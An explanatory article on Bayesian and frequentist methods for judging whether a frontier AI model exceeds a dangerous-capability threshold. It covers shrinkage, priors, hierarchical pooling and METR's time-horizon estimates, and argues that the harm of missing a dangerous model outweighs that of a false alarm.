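# Estimating whether an AI model has crossed a danger threshold when a miss costs more than a false alarm

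## What it means for a model to be above a danger threshold

Developers of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems, test them for abilities that could help someone cause large-scale harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. They compare the results with a capability threshold, the level of ability at or above which a developer treats a model as dangerous and must add safeguards. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have published safety policies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and lists capability thresholds first among the elements those policies share.

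Because the tests are limited and their results are noisy, evaluators can clear a dangerous model or restrict a safe one. The first error is usually much more harmful, and any sensible interpretation of the results has to account for that.

### When a capability counts as dangerous

*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, ties danger to a route by which a particular actor could cause a particular harm. A capability becomes dangerous when it materially weakens an obstacle on that route, and even an impressive capability may not do that. A model that explains uranium enrichment doesn't give an ordinary person centrifuges or fissile material, so the main obstacle remains. The same explanation could be more useful to a state that already has scientists and a civilian nuclear industry.

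One concrete threshold is the level that OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls "High" for biological and chemical capabilities. A model reaches it if it can give "novice" actors, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. The help must let them do more than they could with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. OpenAI requires stronger security controls for a model at High, and safeguards against misuse before releasing it outside the company. At a further level, "Critical", OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* named the first model at that level, in cybersecurity. These definitions date from April 2025 and may not last, since Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face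 breach* (2026) reported in August 2026 that a new version was under way.

### Thresholds for compute, capability and risk

Regulators and companies also use other kinds of thresholds, which are easy to mix up. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sorts them by what they measure.

A compute threshold is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model. The EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. A developer can measure this easily and forecast it before training starts. But training compute is only a rough guide to what the model can do, and a rougher one to the harm that might follow.

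A risk threshold limits the harm itself, combining its likelihood with its severity. Under US aviation rules, for example, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI risk threshold might cap the increase in the chance that criminals use a system to cause a stated amount of economic damage. In principle, harm is the right thing to limit because it is what society cares about. But nobody can yet estimate AI risk reliably, because it depends on how many malicious actors there are, how able and willing they are to use the model, and how well society has prepared. Testing the model doesn't measure these factors.

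A model's capabilities are more closely tied to harm than its training compute is, and they are easier to test than harm itself. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They see training compute as a first filter for finding models that deserve a closer look.

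The vocabulary is looser in practice. OpenAI's 2023 framework called its capability thresholds "risk thresholds", as Koessler and colleagues point out, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses the same phrase when introducing a table of capability thresholds. The difference matters because a model can be well past a capability threshold and never hurt anyone. Being past the threshold means the model could contribute to severe harm if nothing else prevented it.

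### True capability, score and decision

A model's true capability is what it can do when its abilities are fully drawn out. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers have to estimate it from indirect tests and expert judgment because they lack the tools to understand AI models fully.

Evaluators observe a score, which equals the model's true capability plus noise and any systematic error. Noise varies from run to run. For example, the test may include tasks that suit the model, the model's partly random output may happen to go well, or a grader may make a mistake. Systematic error pushes every run in the same direction, so repeating the same test does not remove it. It often comes from weak elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and effort that evaluators use to bring out what a model can do. In its log of changes to its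 safety policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some evaluations in the policy's first year had lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, but it thought the risk of a substantial understatement was low.

Scores can also be too high. Gekker and colleagues describe a test in which a model has to use a security flaw in a piece of software to obtain hidden information. If that task was in the training data, the model may write out a solution from memory, and evaluators will credit it with research ability that it may not have. Blocking internet access prevents the model from looking up a known flaw, but the test then no longer resembles a real attack, because real attackers have the internet.

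The decision is what people do next. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. Developers don't always wait for evidence that a model has reached the threshold. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) provides for "alert thresholds", meant to flag that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. The cut-off is the point at which evaluators act, and deciding where to put it is separate from deciding where danger begins.

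A model can therefore score below the line and still be above it. Anyone with the test records can check the score, but whether the model itself is below the line has to be inferred. That inference assumes that the noise was small enough, that the elicitation was good enough, and that the test resembled the danger. Google makes this inference as a matter of policy. If its assessment indicates that a model has reached none of the levels it tracks, Google accepts the risk because the model "should not possess the capabilities" that would contribute substantially to severe harm.

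### Four possible outcomes, and who pays for them

A model is either at or above the threshold or below it, and evaluators either flag it or clear it. That gives four outcomes.

| | True capability at or above the threshold | True capability below the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| **Evaluators flag the model** | Hit: a dangerous model gets safeguards | False alarm: a safe model gets safeguards it does not need |
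| **Evaluators clear the model** | Miss: a dangerous model goes ahead without them | Correct clearance: a safe model goes ahead |

Statisticians also call a miss a false negative and a false alarm a false positive.

A miss could lead to what OpenAI calls "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Most of this harm would fall on people outside the company who had no part in the decision. It would occur only if someone misused the model and succeeded, so the cost of a miss is best treated as an average over the possible outcomes. If, for illustration, a miss had a one in 1,000 chance of causing $200 billion in damage, its expected cost would be $200 million, even though 999 of every 1,000 such misses would pass without a disaster. Evaluators therefore cannot learn much from the absence of disasters, since most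 of their misses would look just like correct clearances.

A false alarm does less harm than a miss, but the harm is certain and immediate, and it usually affects the developer first. A release may slip, and safeguards take money and computing power. Constantin put the compute overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. Users also get a more restricted model or have to wait for it. Gekker and colleagues add that if a test is too strict, people may over time stop trusting it, and then ignore it when a real danger appears.

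How much worse a miss is than a false alarm probably varies a good deal by field. In cybersecurity, the skills that help an attacker also help a defender find and repair flaws, and CSIS warns against restricting models with these skills so tightly that defenders go without them. A false alarm there may reduce safety as well as revenue. The ratio of the losses from the two errors, known as the loss ratio, determines how cautious an evaluator should be.

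The developer usually decides whether a model is above the threshold, and it has an incentive to decide that the model is below it, because it bears much of the harm from a false alarm but only part of the harm from a miss. Koessler and colleagues argue for fixing the criteria in advance partly because companies have strong reasons to argue in hindsight that a risk was acceptable.

### An example with numbers

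The rest of the vocabulary is easier to explain with an example. The numbers below are illustrative and describe no real model or test.

Suppose a dangerous capability can be expressed on a single scale, with the threshold at 60. Before testing a new model, evaluators look at earlier models and at how the new one was trained. They expect its capability to be around 50, with a standard deviation of 5. The test's errors average zero and also have a standard deviation of 5. Both distributions are normal, so about two thirds of cases lie within one standard deviation of the average. The model's true capability is 62, which is above the threshold, but the evaluators do not know this.

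A single scale is a big simplification. One skill, such as finding security flaws in software, can be treated as a single capability or as several, one for each type of flaw. Developers also often word their thresholds qualitatively. Anthropic has one for AI systems that can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds produce and deploy chemical or biological weapons. The company says it cannot yet specify in great detail beforehand which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed such a threshold. Its threshold for automated research includes numbers, such as a doubling of the pace of AI progress, but applying it still requires judging whether automation plausibly caused the doubling. Google also says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

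Two studies reported by CSIS show how hard it can be to judge whether a model meets a threshold worded this way. In one, non-experts with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. In the other, a trial in a working laboratory with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, AI had no significant effect on whether people completed a multistage task. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether these results amount to meaningful help for a novice. Gekker and colleagues want developers to choose thresholds that experts can agree on, and to debate them while designing the test, before any results are in. Using the number 60 as the threshold simplifies all of this but keeps the evaluators' basic difficulty, since a verdict of "no meaningful help" can be just as mistaken as a score of 58.

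Now suppose that the model takes the test and scores 58.

The *prior* is the probability distribution the evaluators held before they saw this score. It is centered on 50 with a standard deviation of 5, so it gives a model only about a 2% chance of being at 60 or above. A model at 62 is therefore unusual but possible.

The *standard error*, here 5, measures how much the score would typically vary if they repeated the test on the same model. It covers only this noise, not systematic error. More testing reduces it slowly. If a score is an average over independent tasks, halving the standard error takes four times as many tasks.

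Evaluators can use the score and its standard error to calculate a *confidence interval*, a range of values compatible with the result. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, here from about 48 to about 68. The threshold is inside that range, so the score alone doesn't show whether the model is above it. The 95% means that if evaluators repeatedly built intervals this way, 95% of them would contain the true value. People often misread it as the probability that the true value lies within this particular interval. The calculation doesn't take into account what anyone expected beforehand.

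The *likelihood* measures how well each possible true capability would account for the score. A model with a true capability of 62 is about 2.6 times as likely to score 58 as a model at 50. Taken alone, a score of 58 is therefore evidence for 62 over 50, even though it is below the threshold.

The *posterior* is what the evaluators should believe once they have put the prior and the likelihood together. The rule for doing so is Bayes' theorem. With θ for the true capability and x for the score, it reads:

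p(θ | x) ∝ p(x | θ) × p(θ)

The term on the left is the posterior, and the two on the right are the likelihood and the prior. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so the evaluators multiply the likelihood by the prior for every possible value of θ and then rescale the results to add up to one. Unlike a confidence interval, the posterior directly gives a probability that the model is at or above 60. It also depends on the prior. In this example, the evaluators expected a model near 50 but observed a score of 58, so the prior and the likelihood point to different values of θ.

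## How estimates are pulled toward prior expectations

With normal distributions, the best single estimate lies between the prior mean of 50 and the score of 58, at a point that depends on how noisy the test is. Statisticians call the movement from the score toward the prior mean *shrinkage*. Here it lowers the estimate from 58 to 54, further from the model's true capability of 62.

### Shrinkage for scores on a scale

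Let m stand for the prior mean, τ² for the prior variance (the square of the standard deviation) and σ² for the variance of the test noise. Leaving out constants, the prior and the likelihood are:

p(θ) ∝ exp[−(θ − m)² / 2τ²]

p(x | θ) ∝ exp[−(x − θ)² / 2σ²]

Bayes' theorem multiplies the two, and multiplying exponentials means adding their exponents:

p(θ | x) ∝ exp{−½ [(θ − m)²/τ² + (x − θ)²/σ²]}

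The expression in square brackets is a quadratic in θ, so the posterior is another normal distribution. Its mean is the value of θ that makes the brackets as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives (θ − m)/τ² = (x − θ)/σ², and solving for θ gives the shrinkage formula:

posterior mean = m + w × (x − m), where w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The estimate moves from the prior expectation toward the score by a fraction w of the gap between them. This weight is close to 1 when the test's noise is small compared with the spread of the prior, and close to 0 when the noise is comparatively large. The posterior variance is w × σ².

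In the running example both variances are 25, so w is 0.5 and the posterior standard deviation is about 3.5. A score of 58 gives an estimate of 54 and a 4.5% chance that the model is above 60. The estimate is 8 points too low, with 4 points due to random error in the test and 4 due to shrinkage.

If the model had been luckier and scored 64, which is above the threshold of 60, the estimate would be 50 + 0.5 × 14 = 57, still below the threshold. The chance that the model is above 60 would be about 20%, almost nine times what the evaluators believed before the test. Someone who reads only the estimate would see that it is three points below the threshold but would not learn about the 20% chance. The score would have to be 70 for the estimate to reach 60.

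More testing weakens the pull toward the prior. With four times as many independent tasks, the noise standard deviation falls from 5 to 2.5 and w rises to 0.8. The same score of 64 then gives an estimate of 61.2 and a 70% chance that the model is above the threshold. So two models with identical scores can have estimates on opposite sides of the threshold because evaluators tested one more thoroughly.

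Thorough testing is often too expensive. One task in some benchmarks can cost hundreds of dollars to run, according to Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025). They designed *HiBayES*, a statistical framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, partly for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where w is likely to be low.

### Shrinkage for passes and failures

Many tests produce a count of successes instead of a score on a scale. The model attempts a task repeatedly, and evaluators use the count to estimate its underlying success rate, p. The usual prior for p is the beta distribution, Beta(a, b), which has density proportional to pᵃ⁻¹(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹ and mean a/(a + b).

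If the model succeeds s times in n independent attempts, the likelihood is proportional to pˢ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ˢ. Multiplying it by the prior only changes the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a + s, b + n − s). In effect, the prior adds a imaginary successes and b imaginary failures to the record. The posterior mean is:

(a + s) / (a + b + n) = prior mean + w × (s/n − prior mean), where w = n / (n + a + b)

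This is the shrinkage formula again, with the number of real attempts set against the number of imaginary ones.

Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 0.25 and the prior is Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.10 and carries as much weight as ten attempts. The model succeeds 3 times in 10. Its raw rate of 0.30 is above the threshold, but the posterior is Beta(4, 16), with a mean of 0.20. About 26% of the posterior lies above 0.25, compared with 7.5% of the prior. The evidence has made it much more likely that the model is above the threshold, but the best estimate is still below it. If the model had succeeded 30 times in 100, the estimate would have been 0.28, above the threshold.

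Luettgau and colleagues argue for criteria that use probabilities instead of comparing a single estimate with a threshold. In their example, the threshold is 25% correct answers, so the comparison treats 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as risky, a distinction few people would make. Shrinkage strengthens their argument because it can pull the estimate well below the threshold while leaving a substantial probability that the true value is above it.

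A prior that seems to express no opinion can also move the estimate. Beta(1, 1) gives every success rate from 0 to 1 the same probability, but its mean is 0.5, so it pulls low rates upward. With this prior, 3 successes in 10 give an estimate of 0.33 instead of 0.30. Using the raw score as the estimate also involves an assumption. It gives the same estimate as a Bayesian analysis that treats every capability on the scale as equally likely in advance. Few people would claim to believe this about a model whose predecessors they have already tested.

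### Where the pull comes from in AI evaluation

The pull toward prior expectations often comes from a method that evaluators chose for another reason, such as combining many small tests or adjusting for question difficulty. They seldom specify a prior explicitly, such as a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, before a test.

Hierarchical models are the clearest example of estimates being pulled toward a prior. Suppose evaluators test a model in several areas of cybersecurity, with only a few tasks in each. They could analyze each area separately and get very noisy results, or merge all the tasks and lose the differences between areas. *Partial pooling* is a compromise in which they treat the true success rates in the different areas as draws from a common distribution, estimate that distribution from the data, and use it as the prior for each area. In the shrinkage formula, the group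 average replaces m and the variance between areas replaces τ². A low score in one area therefore lowers the estimates in the others.

The method predates language models. Corani, Benavoli and colleagues (2016) used it in *Statistical comparison of classifiers through Bayesian hierarchical modelling* to compare pairs of machine-learning classifiers on many data sets. They found that analyzing the data sets jointly reduced estimation error.

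Luettgau and colleagues apply this kind of pooling to language models. In one example, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered questions from two coding benchmarks and two reasoning benchmarks. The statistical model had levels for the AI model, the domain and the benchmark, and it moved the benchmark estimates toward the averages for their domains. The pooled estimates stayed close to the raw averages, as one would expect with between 257 and 3,498 questions per benchmark.

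With less data, the same settings could pull estimates much closer to the overall average. For the spread between domains, Luettgau and colleagues chose a prior with a scale of 0.1 in log-odds, which is about 2.5 percentage points for success rates near 50%. Their thousands of answers outweighed that prior, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's estimated success rate was 47% in coding and 84% in reasoning. But if a domain had only ten attempts and the spread stayed at 0.1, a rough calculation puts w at about 0.02, so the estimate would keep only a fiftieth of the domain's distance from the overall average.

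This pull toward the group average is a problem when danger is concentrated in one skill. A model might be mediocre in most areas of cybersecurity and excellent at one, but noise also tends to produce one high score among many ordinary ones. Partial pooling cannot distinguish the two cases without more data, so it lowers the high score in both. If the group average is 40 and w is 0.5, a score of 70 in the exceptional area becomes 55.

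*Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues, 2026) pools results across prompts instead of subject areas. Many test prompts are near-copies, so a hundred of them may provide only as much information as a far smaller number of distinct prompts. The researchers grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and assumed a single success rate within each group. They tested this method by running two small language models 25 times on each of four sets of adversarial prompts, which are designed to make a model misbehave. Their analysis predicted held-out results with 4% to 73% less average error than analyses that ignored the grouping.

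The corrections moved estimates in both directions. On one set of prompts, the estimated success rates of the two models changed from 0.31 to 0.26 for Mamba-2.8B and from 0.21 to 0.24 for Pythia-2.8B. Part of the change comes from giving each group of prompts equal weight, which is separate from shrinkage.

The study also has an example of the uniform prior raising low rates. On one set, where both models had a raw success rate of about 0.04, giving each prompt its own Beta(1, 1) prior raised the estimate to 0.07. The formula likewise turns one success in 25 attempts, a rate of 0.04, into 2/27, or 0.074.

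Near-copies also make w too large in the shrinkage formula, because they lead evaluators to overstate n, the number of independent samples. Llewellyn and colleagues found that standard approaches overstate it by a factor of between 1.3 and 5.6. If the ten attempts in the pass/fail example were equivalent to only five independent ones, w would fall from a half to a third and the estimate from 0.20 to 0.17. Correcting for the dependence would make the model look safer, even though the evaluators would only have learned that they have less evidence about it than they thought.

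How much these methods change a published score depends mostly on how much data there is. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, recommend a related technique, the generalized linear mixed model, which treats the difficulties of individual questions as draws from a common distribution. *New Report*, a summary of their work by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a trial on 22 frontier language models and three benchmarks. When its assumptions held, the technique gave accuracy estimates similar to those from simpler methods, with narrower confidence intervals. So shrinkage need not distort results on large public benchmarks. Tests for dangerous capabilities are often smaller, and on those tests a few points may decide whether a model gets extra safeguards.

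Item response theory, which educational testers developed for exams, is another route. It estimates a test-taker's ability together with the difficulty of each question. In its simplest form, the Rasch model, the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp[−(θ − d)])

where θ is ability and d is the difficulty of the question. The attraction is easy to see in an example from Xiao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence in Large Language Model Evaluation*. Two models each answer one of two questions correctly, so both score 50%. But if 90% of models can answer one question and only 20% can answer the other, the two results hardly look equal.

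Testers commonly assume that ability, θ, is normally distributed across the population, and they use that distribution as a prior. The prior affects estimates most when scores are extreme. If a model answers every question correctly, the likelihood keeps rising as θ increases, so the data alone give no finite estimate. The prior makes the estimate finite by pulling it toward the population mean, which means the estimate depends heavily on what other models can do.

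Xiao and colleagues doubt that a normal distribution suits a small collection of language models. They instead placed new models relative to six known ones, from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which answered 14% of their questions correctly, to o1, which answered 82%. They gave each interval between neighbors a prior probability proportional to its width. This prior still assumes an 18% chance that any new model will beat o1. With 20 questions, the method gave at least 65% probability to a single interval for each model tested. With ten or fewer, the highest probability fell below 50%.

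Some methods produce the same pull without mentioning a prior at all. Penalized regression chooses the estimate that fits the data best after adding a charge for straying from a default value. For a single score, it minimizes:

(x − θ)² + λ(θ − m)²

The solution is m + (x − m)/(1 + λ), which equals the posterior mean when λ = σ²/τ². Analysts often describe the penalty as a technical way to keep estimates stable, so readers may not realize that it acts as a prior.

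Evaluators can also build a prior from an earlier model's results. Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Pass@k*, simulated eight models, made small random changes to each, and tried to rank the updated versions. Adding results from the old versions made the rankings more accurate when there were only a few trials of the new ones. With 16 old trials per question, though, the old results began to reduce accuracy as new ones accumulated, because the old data still carried too much weight. Updates to real models can be larger than these simulated changes, in which case a prior taken from the earlier model may be wrong.

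Not everyone accepts priors. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), a toolkit for small AI evaluations, takes a frequentist approach, which assigns no prior probabilities to a model's capability. It acknowledges that one of its recommendations for confidence intervals is evidence in favor of Bayesian methods. Evaluators who follow this approach and report the raw rate with an interval avoid shrinkage, but they also give up the benefits that led statisticians to adopt shrinkage.

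### Why statisticians shrink their estimates

Shrinking the estimate toward the prior mainly improves average accuracy. Hariri and colleagues point out that the posterior mean has the lowest expected squared error of any estimate, given the prior. In the running example, the raw score has an average squared error of 25 and the shrunken estimate 12.5. Evaluators using raw scores would need a test twice as long to match that.

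This calculation assumes that the prior is right. In the 1950s, Charles Stein published a stranger result that doesn't need that assumption. *Shrinkage Estimation in Multilevel Normal Models* (Morris and Lysy, 2012) traces the theory that grew out of it. Suppose someone has to estimate three or more normal means, each from its own sample. Stein showed that shrinking all the sample averages toward a fixed point, by an amount set by a suitable formula, gives a lower expected total squared error than using the averages themselves, whatever the true means are. The point can be chosen arbitrarily, and the means need not be related.

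Many statisticians were unimpressed at first. John Tukey suggested in 1972 that the savings in practice would be no more than ten percent. Efron and Morris answered such doubts with three applied problems. One used real data on the disease toxoplasmosis, and they constructed the other two so that they could check the estimates against the true values. They reported favorable results and described them as typical of their experience.

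Stein's guarantee, however, covers only the total error, not the error of any particular estimate. In the running example, shrinkage cuts the average squared error from 25 to about 6 for a model whose true capability is exactly 50. For a model at 62, it raises the error from 25 to about 42, because the estimate now averages 56. Shrinkage increases the error for any model more than about 8.7 points from the prior mean, which includes every model at or above the threshold of 60.

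In this example, shrinkage makes the estimates worse for all the dangerous models and better for most of the others. It still reduces the average error because dangerous models are rare. Shrinkage is therefore reasonable if all errors of a given size matter equally, but much less suitable if the purpose of testing is to find the dangerous models.

The other reason for shrinking estimates is that high scores are often lucky. The best results picked from a noisy set overstate the truth on average, which statisticians call the winner's curse. In the example, models that score 60 or more average 63.2, but their true capability averages only 56.6.

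van Zwet and Cator (2020), in *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink*, prove several results about this effect in scientific research. Journals and readers tend to favor statistically significant findings, and the two authors show that an estimate which passes this filter exaggerates the size of the true effect on average. The exaggeration is worse when the study is less likely to detect the effect. If that likelihood is below about one half, the usual 95% confidence interval also contains the truth less than 95% of the time among significant results.

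The filter is easy to see in published work. Van Zwet and Cator plotted more than a million results from medical papers, each divided by its standard error, and found a conspicuous shortage of values between −2 and 2, where results are not statistically significant.

Shrinkage removes the exaggeration in high scores if the prior is correct. Among models that score 64, the average true capability is 57, which is also the estimate the shrinkage formula gives. Selecting the high scores doesn't bias this estimate, because the calculation already accounts for the score.

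How much to shrink an estimate varies widely between fields. *A proposal for informative default priors scaled by the standard error* (van Zwet and Gelman, 2020) estimated suitable priors from 86 replications of psychology studies and 178 late-stage clinical trials. For a result that was just significant, the psychology prior divided the estimated effect by 1.7 and the clinical prior divided it by 1.15. An apparent effect of 10 would become about 5.9 in psychology and 8.7 in a clinical trial. The clinical prior shrinks estimates less because large, expensive trials tend to have much less noise relative to the effects they measure.

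van Zwet and Gelman warn that too little shrinkage leads to exaggerated findings and too much could lead researchers to miss real discoveries. In most sciences the first problem has caused more embarrassment. It is natural, then, for van Zwet and Cator to describe understating an effect as "more conservative" than overstating it, and to suggest that this may often be preferable.

For a dangerous capability, a conservative estimate is a high one rather than a low one, because an underestimate can lead to a miss and an overestimate only to a false alarm. An evaluator who follows the usual scientific habit of guarding against exaggerated estimates is therefore protected mainly against the less harmful mistake. The posterior still gives a model with a score of 64 a 20% chance of being above the threshold. Evaluators go wrong when they compare only the posterior's mean with the threshold, which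 ignores both that chance and the harm each mistake would do.

### Why good estimates give a bad count

Counting the models whose best available estimates are above a threshold gives a badly wrong answer for how many models on the market are actually above it, even when the prior is exactly right. This matters when a regulator wants to know how many models are above the threshold, rather than which ones.

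Suppose the true capabilities of a large population of models follow the prior in the running example, so about 2.3% of the models are above 60. Raw scores include noise, which makes them vary more than true capabilities, so more than 2.3% of them exceed 60. Shrunken estimates vary less than true capabilities, so fewer than 2.3% of them exceed 60.

| | Standard deviation, short test | Share above 60, short test | Standard deviation, long test | Share above 60, long test |
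|---|---|---|---|---|
| True capability | 5.0 | 2.3% | 5.0 | 2.3% |
| Raw scores | 7.1 | 7.9% | 5.6 | 3.7% |
| Shrunken estimates | 3.5 | 0.23% | 4.5 | 1.3% |

The short test has a noise standard deviation of 5, and the long test has four times as many tasks. Out of 10,000 models, about 228 are dangerous. On the short test, raw scores put 786 models above the danger threshold, while shrunken estimates put only 23 above it.

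The shortfall arises because each estimate keeps only a fraction w of its score's distance from the prior mean. The estimates therefore have a variance of w × τ², which is 12.5 here, while true capabilities have a variance of 25. The missing 12.5 is the uncertainty that remains about each individual model, which a list of posterior means leaves out. van Zwet and Cator derive the same relationship for effects centered on zero and find that raw estimates overstate the average size of the effects by the same factor by which shrunken estimates understate it. In the running example that factor is about 1.4. Far from the average, even a modest change in spread greatly changes the count, so the number of shrunken estimates above 60 is too small by a factor of ten.

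Differences in how much models are tested also distort comparisons between them. *All Maps of Parameter Estimates Are Misleading* (Gelman and Price, 1999) describes a similar problem in maps of quantities such as cancer rates by county. The highest and lowest observed rates appear disproportionately in counties with little data, where chance has the most influence. Adjusting the rates for this noise creates other problems.

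The table shows how test length can affect which AI models appear dangerous. Suppose developers give half the models the short test and half the long one, and the two groups are equally capable. On raw scores, the briefly tested models are about twice as likely as the others to be above 60. On shrunken estimates, they are less than a fifth as likely. A list of dangerous models based on shrunken estimates would therefore consist mostly of thoroughly tested ones. If an estimate above 60 triggered costly safeguards, developers would also have a reason to test less, since a brief test leaves the estimate closer to a reassuring prior.

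The regulator gets the right count by instead adding up each model's posterior probability of being above 60. Over the whole population, these probabilities average 2.3%, whichever test the developers used. A model that scores 64 on the short test adds 0.2 to this total but nothing to a count of estimates above 60.

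## What happens when the prior expectation is wrong

Adding up posterior probabilities gives the regulator the right count only if the prior is right. Suppose a new generation of models centers on 58 instead of 50, with the same spread as before, and evaluators keep using the old prior. Out of 10,000 new models, about 3,446 are above the threshold of 60. With the short test, the regulator's total is about 1,151, roughly a third of the true number, because the old prior makes each model's probability of being above the threshold too low.

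The old prior distorts the estimate for a single model in the same way. It turns a score of 64 into an estimate of 57 and a 20% chance of being above 60. With a prior centered on 58, the same score gives an estimate of 61 and a 61% chance. The error in the estimate is 1 − w times the error in the prior mean, which here is half of eight points, or four. This error is largest when there has been little testing. On the long test, where w is 0.8, the outdated prior lowers the estimate by only 1.6 points, and the chance of being above 60 is 70% instead of 89%.

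### How priors go out of date

Evaluators can base a prior on earlier models, a trend, related benchmarks or expert judgment. When capabilities are rising quickly, a prior based on any of these tends to be too low.

Priors based on earlier models' results go out of date fastest. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In the nine months after METR's first paper on time horizons, they grew about sixfold. A prior centered on the best model from the start of that period would have been too low by a factor of about six at the end.

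The same problem affects methods that place a new model among older ones. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, ran benchmark questions through eight Qwen3 models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters. They kept the questions that every model below a certain size failed and every larger one answered correctly, then used them to find where a new model ranked among the eight. They decided against using the older OPT and Llama 2 families for comparison because those models no longer represented the state of the art. Qwen3 will also become outdated. Once a new model can answer everything the largest Qwen3 model can, the method can't measure how much stronger the new model is.

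A prior can be kept current by extrapolating a trend, but the estimated trend can change. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 and re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time fell from 165 days to 131 for the trend since 2023, and from 109 days to 89 for the trend since 2024. Over a year, the horizon grows 4.6-fold if it doubles every 165 days and 17-fold if it doubles every 89. The starting points for extrapolation also changed. GPT-5's estimated horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from the choice of tasks.

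Larger models usually score higher than smaller ones, but not always. On GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions, the Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters scored 39.9% and the one with 8 billion scored 44.4%. Hu and colleagues suspect that such reversals occur because models have memorized some benchmark questions.

A related benchmark is useful only while it tracks the capability in question. METR found that time horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter. A prior carried over from software to visual tasks would have been far too high. Benchmarks also distinguish models less well as scores approach the maximum. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 89.8% and a model almost 30 times larger scored 94.4%, so a prior based on GSM8K would barely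 distinguish them.

Expert judgment can account for things that no benchmark covers, but experts base their expectations partly on the models they have already used, and they often have to guess at quantities that nobody has measured. METR cites a forecasting model from the group AI Futures, in which changing one assumption, about how the growth of time horizons accelerates, moves the predicted arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2050. There is little data to show which value is right.

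### A penalty that raised some estimates and lowered others

A prior can also be wrong from the start, as METR found in early 2026 when it corrected a mistake in its calculation of time horizons. A regularization penalty had distorted the estimates in both directions.

Each AI model attempts about 230 tasks, usually eight times each, and either passes or fails. METR then fits a curve that relates success to task length:

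P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(log h − log t)])

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β is the slope, which determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The formula resembles the Rasch model, with task length in place of question difficulty and a slope added. The 80% horizon, the task length at which the AI model succeeds four times in five, is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the two horizons are further apart when the curve is flatter.

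The usual way to fit such a curve is to choose the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most probable, which means maximizing the logarithm of the likelihood. Until March 3, 2026, the software maximized this instead:

10 × log-likelihood − β²

The β² term favors flatter curves because it acts as a prior centered on a slope of zero. A slope of zero would mean that a model is as likely to complete a ten-hour task as a ten-second one, and METR had no good reason to pull the slope toward that value.

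A penalty on the slope also changes the 50% horizon, h, because h still has to fit the data. At the best-fitting h, the weighted total of predicted passes across all tasks must equal the weighted total of observed passes. The penalty doesn't contain h, so this condition still holds when the penalty flattens the curve. The flatter curve must therefore pivot around the task lengths where most of the data lie, which keeps the overall success rate the same.

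As a rough picture, suppose the curve pivots at one hour, where the model's success rate is p. Rearranging the formula gives, in hours:

h = [p / (1 − p)]^(1/β)

Lowering β raises h if p is above one half and reduces h if p is below one half. The table shows what happens to two imaginary models when the slope falls from 1 to 0.8.

| | 50% horizon, slope 1 | 50% horizon, slope 0.8 | 80% horizon, slope 1 | 80% horizon, slope 0.8 |
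|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong model (75% success at one hour) | 3 hours | 3 hours 57 minutes | 45 minutes | 42 minutes |
| Weak model (25% success at one hour) | 20 minutes | 15 minutes | 5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

A strong model passes most of the tasks, so its 50% horizon is longer than most of them. A flatter curve makes this horizon longer still because it falls to 50% more gradually. A weak model's 50% horizon lies among the short tasks, and a flatter curve makes it shorter. A flatter curve also shortens the 80% horizon for both models, because that horizon is below the task length where the flatter and steeper curves cross.

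The real estimates followed this pattern. The penalty tended to lower 50% horizons for weak models and raise them for strong ones, with less effect on models in between, and it generally lowered 80% horizons. Removing the penalty's influence reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

The penalty would have made the strongest models look more dangerous than the data implied if a developer had based its danger threshold on the 50% horizon, but safer if it had used the 80% horizon. Because a pull toward an arbitrary value can err in either direction, evaluators can't treat it as a form of caution.

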